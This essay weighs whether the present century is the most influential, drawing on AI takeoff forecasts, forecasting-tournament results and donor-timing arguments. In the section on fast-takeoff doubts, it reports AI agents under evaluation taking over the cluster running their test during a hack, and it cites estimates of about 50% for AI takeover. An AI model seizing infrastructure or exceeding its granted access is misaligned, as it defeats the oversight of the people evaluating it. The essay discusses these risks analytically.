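Lifland and his AI Futures colleagues expect a takeoff of months to a few years. They forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They call this Top-Expert-Dominating AI, because it would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. They also cite a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which predicts superintelligence in about a year if better software can sustain an intelligence explosion without more chips.

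In August, Halstead explained how he estimates the time from an Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. He starts with many simulated takeoffs from the group's model. The model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip design and manufacturing, so he thinks its longest takeoffs are too long. He therefore randomly caps each simulation at two years, five years, ten years or not at all. An eight-year takeoff has a 50% chance of staying at eight years, a 25% chance of becoming five and a 25% chance of becoming two.

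He also worries that the model's shortest takeoffs are too short, since some steps in real research have to happen one after another. He therefore sets a minimum of six months in a quarter of cases. The group had already slowed the model down for a similar reason, after realising that a company has to train a new model before it can benefit from a better algorithm.

Halstead set the caps and the six-month floor by judgement rather than measurement. They are sensible corrections, but someone who expected factories to be a serious obstacle could choose different limits and get a takeoff several times as long.

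Paul Christiano is also worried about the next few years. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a set of lectures from November, Christiano (2026) predicts that AI will start improving much faster within a year or two, as it begins to automate AI research. He thinks this could soon lead to billions of AI agents that outperform the best humans at almost everything.

### Why sooner and faster can mean less influence

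A short timeline leaves less time to do anything useful. Mowshowitz separates the date when a given AI system arrives from the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change what happens. A donor's grants have to take effect before the second date. Lifland said in November that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. If that happens, a grant that pays for a three-year doctorate in AI safety will achieve nothing, however important the period is.

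In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he expected an intelligence explosion to be too fast and recommended slowing it down. If AI arrives sooner, people have less time to act, so a fall in I can more than cancel a rise in T. Suppose D and L stay at 0.8, and people have a 20% chance of being able to steer AI if it arrives within ten years and a 60% chance if it arrives later this century. Someone who gives early arrival a 10% chance and later arrival 57% has a T of 0.67 and a credence in the hinge hypothesis of 23%. If they change those figures to 60% and 30%, T rises to 0.9 but their credence falls to 19%.

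Early arrival also means that part of this century's influence is already in the past. Perhaps the best opportunity was to help found the field of AI safety in 2005. In that case, this could still be the most influential century, but a donor in 2026 would be too late to use that opportunity.

AI also attracts money and people, which can reduce the value of an extra pound. Under a common assumption about diminishing returns, that value is proportional to how good the opportunities are, divided by how much people already spend on them. If AI makes the opportunities five times as good but spending rises 20-fold, an extra pound does a quarter as much good as before. Billions of AI agents would further reduce a human's share of the world's work, much as Shulman argued that growing populations do.

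The METR report is a reason not to take this argument too far. Four people produced it in 11 weeks, less than a year of one person's work, and it changed the forecasts of several prominent researchers within days. In few areas with that much at stake can so little work still have such an effect. But METR needed Anthropic to give it access, so another four researchers with the same funding might not have been able to do the same. Nobody knows yet whether the report will change what AI companies do.

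The last problem is that a decisive event may be impossible to steer. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, but influence depends on how far people can reduce that risk. Extra resources would achieve little if the best available precautions lowered it only to 45%, whereas people today would have extraordinary influence if those precautions could lower it to 10%. Christiano hopes the risk will turn out to be below 50% but thinks it stays exceptionally high even with realistic policies. He also doesn't think any current method for making AI systems honest is reliable. Mowshowitz hasn't seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027.

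A slowdown might help, and it is more plausible than it was a few years ago. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express. Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not. If companies and governments can agree to slow down, I is higher because people will have used one way to affect the outcome and will have more time to find others.

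### Doubts about a fast takeoff

David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) argues against the idea that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they far exceed humans. One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that improving computer chips at the historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also argues that any process with several necessary parts is eventually limited by the slowest one, and that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

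An explosion is possible even if ideas get harder to find, because each improvement also adds to the supply of researchers. Suppose that doubling the quality of AI software doubles the amount of research AI can do. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, it takes only three-quarters as long. When the first doubling takes a year, all later ones would fit within the following three years, though some physical limit would eventually stop them. If each doubling instead needs three times as much research as the last, it takes 1.5 times as long, and progress slows down. The disagreement is therefore about whether each doubling needs more or less than twice as much research as the one before.

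METR's findings don't settle this. Progress at Anthropic sped up without any acceleration in the growth of computing power. A feedback loop would produce such a speed-up, but a useful tool that then ran into diminishing returns would also produce a single speed-up. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, though METR considered those answers very weak evidence. Even so, 12 is much larger than the factor of 1.7 by which AI seems to have sped up overall progress, and a gap that large fits Thorstad's point about bottlenecks.

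Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up all progress by a factor of 1.7 is a much bigger achievement than making employees 1.7 times as productive. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

A reader of Karnofsky's series raised a different objection, based on economic growth. The world economy has doubled three times since 1965, yet its growth rate has fallen from about 6% to about 3% a year. Earlier in history, growth normally sped up over that many doublings, so the reader suspected that growth rates had already peaked. Karnofsky agreed that this was important. He said that based on economic trends alone, he would put the probability of a growth explosion this century well below 50%, maybe at 5% to 10%, and that his higher figure came from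 evidence about AI. The slowdown is a good reason to doubt an explosion without AI, but it is weaker evidence against one in which machines make up for a shortage of researchers.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may be very important but deny that it will take over quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet. They distinguish three steps: inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to change how they work. The last step is usually slow. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread too, and expect people to keep control of it through fairly ordinary means such as audits and monitoring.

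Their comparison is less unusual than it might seem from the alarm in November. When the Forecasting Research Institute's experts rated AI's likely impact by 2040, they gave the highest probability, 35%, to an impact comparable to electricity's.

One reply is that the companies building AI can use a new model in their own research as soon as it exists, without waiting for hospitals or law firms to adopt it. MacAskill warned that slow adoption by governments may even add to the danger. AI systems can also affect people who never chose to use them. Christiano gives the example of AI agents that OpenAI was testing, which took over the computer cluster running their evaluation as part of a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. He thinks the incident unfolded almost as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles or try to take full control.

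Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably reply that taking over a computer cluster is far from taking over the world. The disagreement is about D, whether a company's rapid progress in the laboratory would become lasting power outside it before anyone else could respond. With T at 0.9, I and L each at 0.5 and D at 0.1, the credence is 2.3%, compared with 28.8% for someone who expects a fast takeoff that people can steer. Someone who thinks these two scenarios are equally likely should have a credence of about 16%, and evidence that AI will arrive a few years sooner should change that figure only if it also makes one scenario more likely than the other.

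## How far these probabilities can be trusted

A weather forecaster can test her probabilities by checking whether it rains on about 70% of the days when she said 70%. Nobody can test a credence in the hinge hypothesis this way, because the hypothesis compares this century with every later one. Someone in 2500 might refute it by pointing to a more influential century, but nobody could confirm it until history was over.

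Even a complete history might not settle which century was the most influential. Historians can record what people did in each century, but influence depends on what one more unit of resources would have done. MacAskill and Shulman both knew how 1960 turned out but still disagreed about how much an altruist could have achieved then.

Parts of the claim are easier to check because they are dated forecasts, such as AI timelines and predictions that economic growth will speed up tenfold. In the formula T × D × I × L + R, we will be able to check T by 2100, but it may take centuries to check D, the chance that AI determines the long-run future. I and L involve the same unobservable comparison as the hypothesis itself.

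Small probabilities are hard to score even when they come with a date. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2120 at 1 in 6. Suppose someone else puts it at 1%. If no catastrophe happens, the evidence favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.19 (99% divided by 83.3%). A catastrophe would favour Ord's estimate by a factor of nearly 17, but it might leave nobody alive to compare the two.

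### A tournament on existential risk

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes one group of 89 experts on particular dangers and another of 80 superforecasters with good records of short-term forecasting.

Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and later joined mixed groups where the two could argue with each other. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the results to estimate the danger from biotechnology, participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The organisers paid for accuracy on questions that would be answered soon. On distant questions, they paid participants for predicting what others would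 say, which rewards careful thought but can't show who is right.

| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Participants could also earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds. After months of discussion, one group's estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was still about eight times the other's. If each group had thought the other equally well informed, their estimates should have moved closer together.

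One participant later said that the format kept people from getting deep into particular disagreements, and that most of those worried about AI seemed to know machine learning only superficially. Another participant had complained from the other side of the debate. So participants may have failed to agree because the arguments were weak, or only because few people examined them properly.

*The Returns to Science* treats these forecasts as the "gold standard" for its purpose, but warns that they may still be wrong. Like Ord's 1 in 6, they also estimate only the danger, not whether people can do more about it now than at any other time.

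### What the early results showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers, and the institute graded the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. That paper counts 172 questions in all, while *The Returns to Science* counts 59, presumably because many questions asked about several dates.

Both groups had expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened.

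| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four. In each row, their probability was between 2 and 4 times the superforecasters'. Much the same advances in language models produced all four results, so the combined factor in favor of trusting the experts about AI may be closer to 3, which is about what a single row provides. Multiplying the four factors gives about 65, which would be strong evidence if the results were independent.

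The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024; the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, but this made their forecasts more accurate only on AI.

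Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public.

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. By the second year the experts' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its current panel was also substantially underestimating progress.

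This is a reason to expect AI somewhat earlier than these groups' medians, and so to raise T. By how much is unclear, because a model can score highly on a mathematics test without being able to run a laboratory or a company. For someone who already expects transformative AI this century, a higher T adds little to the probability of the hinge hypothesis.

The tournament's organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views about the long run to trust, but so far it hasn't. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero.

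This may be partly because three years of results are too few. More questions will be answered in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom affirms by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%, so the result would favour the experts by a factor of 9 if he does and the superforecasters by a factor of less than 1.1 if he doesn't.

A longer forecasting record wouldn't remove the main difficulty. Two forecasters could agree about every benchmark and every date up to 2040, while one thinks that whoever controls the first superintelligence will control the future for good and the other thinks that power will keep changing hands as it always has. They would have identical scores in 2040 even though their credences in the hinge hypothesis could differ tenfold.

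### Testing inside views

Forecasting accuracy over a few years also matters to MacAskill's change of mind, because he argued in his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that inside-view reasoning had repeatedly beaten the outside view on COVID, vaccines, solar power and AI. He said he had checked this only informally, so he chose the cases after knowing how they turned out.

Judging forecasters by examples chosen after the results are known makes chance look like skill. If 100 people each predict five coin tosses, about three will get all five right. Someone who looked only at those three would see a perfect record. MacAskill's forecasters weren't guessing at random, and some had won bets against the market, but his list has the same weakness. It includes solar power, where optimists about technology were right, and omits hydrogen, where they were wrong.

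The inside and outside views are also hard to tell apart. MacAskill explains that taking COVID seriously in February 2020 meant extending an exponential curve. Extending a curve is also a standard outside-view method. He says the inside view often looks for a deeper trend, such as the number of infections, which implies that a more familiar trend is about to break. That distinction is useful, but forecasters have to decide which trend is deeper before they see the result.

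*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey of AI researchers, cites a long-term study in which political experts made worse predictions than crude statistical extrapolation. The paper still offers some hope for AI forecasts, because progress in fields such as computer hardware and genomics has been surprisingly regular.

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or things that change slowly. Such rules can do well on average and still miss rare breaks in trend, and the hinge hypothesis is a claim about such a break.

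A fair test therefore has to count false alarms. Suppose forecasters answer 50 yes-or-no questions, each about whether a dramatic change will happen, and the answer turns out to be yes for three of them. Each forecast's score is the squared gap between its probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower totals are better. An outside-view forecaster who says 2% every time totals 2.90.

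An inside-view forecaster says 30% on ten questions, including the three where the change happens, and 2% on the rest. Her total is 2.12, so she wins despite seven false alarms. If she had said 30% on 20 questions, including the same three, her total would be 3.01 and she would lose, even though a list of her successes would be the same.

For such a test, neutral organisers would choose the questions and the scoring rule before anyone knew the answers. The questions would cover some fields where enthusiasts tend to be disappointed. Each side would write down its method, its probabilities and who counts as a member, and the organisers would publish every result. Until somebody does this, MacAskill's experience is a fair reason to take inside-view forecasts of technology more seriously, but weak evidence about what technology will do to the distant future.

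### People who thought their own time was decisive

Another kind of track record comes from people in the past who believed that they lived at a turning point. In a footnote to *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill quotes John Adams, later the second US president, who thought that traces of the institutions Americans were then founding would survive for thousands of years. Adams expected that if these institutions began badly, they could return to the right path only by accident.

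It's hard to say whether Adams was wrong. The constitution has lasted more than two centuries and influenced many others, but he was talking about thousands of years. Some of the beliefs people count as false alarms are too recent to have been proved wrong.

A commenter on the post, a Baha'i since 1985, described a religious version of the claim. As the commenter understands it, the religion teaches that most human flourishing lies in the far future and that two developments now under way will largely determine that future's values: the end of war as a driving force in history and the spread of the Baha'i Faith itself. People can evidently accept both longtermism and the hinge hypothesis without forecasting anything about AI.

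Another commenter doubted that such beliefs had been common. This commenter suspected that for most of history people thought, correctly, that they were part of a stagnant or cyclical process nobody could really change. The commenter wanted to know what proportion of people before about 1500 thought their time was special, but had no figures. Someone replied that religious groups expecting a total transformation had often existed in significant numbers, whereas the idea of steady progress was new and arose when progress began.

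If the commenter is right, false alarms were rarer than MacAskill's list of momentous periods implies. How much this helps the hinge hypothesis depends on which centuries we compare ours with. Suppose people had good evidence that their time was decisive in all five centuries since 1500, but in none of the 45 before. If we count all 50 centuries, the false-positive rate is 10% and our own evidence has a Bayes factor of 10. If we count only the last five, the rate is 100% and the factor is 1.

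Future centuries will probably resemble the last five more than the 45 before them, since people in them will also have powerful technology and a sense of change. The rarity of such beliefs in the ancient world is therefore good evidence that our time is more influential than antiquity, but much weaker evidence about whether the 22nd century will be more influential than ours.

### Who stays to the end of a long argument

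Philip Trammell's *But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?* makes a point about long arguments that Karnofsky's critic borrowed. That point also helps explain who publishes probabilities.

Suppose each of five steps in an argument loses a fifth of the readers who reach it. Out of 1,000 readers, 328 will finish. A journalist who asks people who have studied the whole argument what they think of it will find only those 328, all of whom accept it. They are also the people most likely to write the next paper, answer the next survey or decide which research to fund.

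The disbelief of the other 672 deserves more weight if most of them left because a step looked false than if they left out of boredom. Boredom is weak evidence against an argument, because readers give up on correct arguments too.

The sceptical case also has several steps. MacAskill's 2019 argument needed a uniform prior, a very long future and a limit on how strong informal arguments can be, and Ord rejected the uniform prior. A long chain of steps is therefore a reason to distrust confident conclusions on either side, not a special reason to accept a tiny probability.

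A partial remedy is to choose readers for reasons other than their interest in the argument, and pay them to keep reading. The 2022 tournament did roughly this with its superforecasters, who still put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.38%. Their doubts are harder to dismiss than a casual reader's. But they also gave only a 2.3% chance to an AI result that was achieved within three years, so their judgement about AI is open to question too.

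Selection affects the arguments as well as the readers, because people pass on the arguments they find convincing. A commenter on MacAskill's post modelled this with three possible explanations of why we seem to live at the hinge of history. The commenter started with a 0.1% probability that the hinge hypothesis is true, 1% that there are convincing but mistaken arguments for it, and 10% that we live in a simulation. If each would make the hypothesis look equally plausible, then observing that it does look plausible raises all three probabilities about ninefold, to 0.9% for the hinge, 9% for mistaken arguments and 90% for a simulation.

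Without the simulation, the hinge gets about 9% and the mistaken arguments 91%. This assumes a 1% chance that people would find a convincing but mistaken argument, which seems far too low, because intelligent people have spent years looking for reasons why the present matters. If the chance was 20%, the hinge falls to 0.5%. The model also treats every convincing argument alike, so it underrates those that have since gained better evidence, such as measured trends in AI.

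### Estimates from the same circle

The published estimates come from a small group of people who read and advise one another. In his 2019 post, MacAskill thanked eight people who had influenced his thinking, including Ord, Trammell, Shulman and Karnofsky. Karnofsky credited Shulman and Christiano, and relied on reports that Open Philanthropy produced while he ran it. MacAskill took the definition of influence in his chapter from Trammell's model of philanthropy.

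Averaging forecasts works best when their errors are independent, because forecasts that are too high then tend to offset those that are too low. In the tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. Taking the median could not help much on the AI questions, because most people were wrong in the same direction.

A standard formula gives the effect of correlation between estimates on the reliability of their average. If n estimates vary equally and each pair has a correlation of r, their average is as reliable as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent estimates. For eight people with a correlation of 0.6, that is about 1.5. Recruiting more people from the same circle hardly helps, since even with an unlimited number of them, the average would be less reliable than that of two independent estimates.

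Nobody has measured the correlation here, and 0.6 is only an illustration. The group doesn't agree about everything, since its priors alone differ by a factor of thousands. But MacAskill took his old figure of about 20% for existential risk from Ord, so a reader who treated the two men's figures as separate support for 20% would have counted Ord's estimate twice.

### Ranking first is not the same as doing the most good

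Even if somebody solved all these problems and found the exact probability that this century is the most influential, a donor couldn't decide what to do from that alone. A commenter on MacAskill's post pointed out that the decision depends on how much good resources can be expected to do in each century, which is a different quantity.

Suppose a donor can spend one unit now or pass it, with no growth or loss, to an altruist in the 22nd century. She thinks there is a 40% chance that civilisation will soon end whatever anyone does. If so, this century ranks first among those that remain, but her unit achieves 1 if spent now and nothing if passed on. In the other 60% of cases, it achieves 5 if spent now and 20 if passed on. The expected value is 3.4 for spending now and 12 for waiting, so she should wait, even though this century has a 40% chance of ranking first.

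In a second case, she gives this century only a 1% chance of ranking first, because there is a 1% chance that AI is about to settle the future and that careful work can affect how. If so, her unit achieves 2,000 now and nothing later. In the other 99% of cases, it achieves 5 now and 10 later. Spending now therefore achieves about 25 in expectation, and waiting about 10. The better choice has changed from saving to spending, even though her credence in the hinge hypothesis has fallen from 40% to 1%.

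Another commenter observed that some century has to rank first even if all centuries are nearly equal in influence. The probability that this century ranks first therefore doesn't measure how much more influential it is than the others. If the most influential century is only 10% more influential than the average one, it hardly matters which century it is.

It also leaves out whether the money will arrive. MacAskill argued in the comments that a small donor can expect a return of at least 2% a year, and that the annual chance of losing the fund, including to people with worse values, is lower than that. A reader replied with very limited data on two groups of people, who had lost their commitment to their values at rates of 11% and 18% a year over five years. The reader also guessed that charities keep to their founders' values for about a decade after the founders leave.

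A fund that earns 5% a year and has a 1% annual chance of being lost in this way is worth, in expectation, about 48 times its starting value after 100 years. With an 11% annual chance of loss, it is worth about a thousandth of its starting value. MacAskill thought altruists could do better than most foundations by writing down precise values, choosing successors carefully and spreading the money across countries. The reader thought this was possible but unlikely, since religious groups with explicit creeds had tried similar things.

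Waiting also works only if later people can recognise a better opportunity. One commenter suspected they might never be able to, because history may not contain enough evidence. MacAskill thought they might be able to, and could imagine evidence that would make him confident he was living at the most influential time in history.

### What to state alongside a credence

A probability such as "10%" conveys little on its own. Karnofsky gave a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century "in one sense or another", a description so broad that it is hard to say what would make the estimate wrong. MacAskill's 2019 post was better because it gave a definition, a prior and a range.

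Ines, the hypothetical forecaster with an 8% credence in the hinge hypothesis, could make her number more useful as follows.

- **The exact claim.** An extra unit of resources for direct work will do more expected long-run good in the 21st century than in any other, past or future.
- **The prior.** She started from one in 1,000, so her evidence has a combined Bayes factor of about 87. (Starting from MacAskill's one in 100,000, she would have needed about 8,700, and from Ord's 5% only 1.7.)
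- **The range.** Her weakest guess is that a sixth of the scenarios in which this century has the greatest total effect are also ones in which it offers the most influence per unit. If that share could be anywhere from a twentieth to a half, her credence could be anywhere from 3% to 22%.
- **What would change it.** If AI had stalled by 2050, she might cut her 80% for transformative AI this century to 50%, which would lower her credence to 5.5%. If transformative AI arrived and power stayed widely spread for a decade afterwards, she might cut the chance of its settling the future from 50% to 10%, which would leave her at about 3%. Good evidence that modest spending can greatly reduce the danger might double her guess of a sixth and take her to 15%.

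Donors would also want her estimate of how much more good a unit of resources does now than if she passed it on, after allowing for growth and losses. She could also publish forecasts about AI over the next six to 24 months, the period for which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends regular tournaments. Readers could then check at least her view of AI progress within a couple of years.
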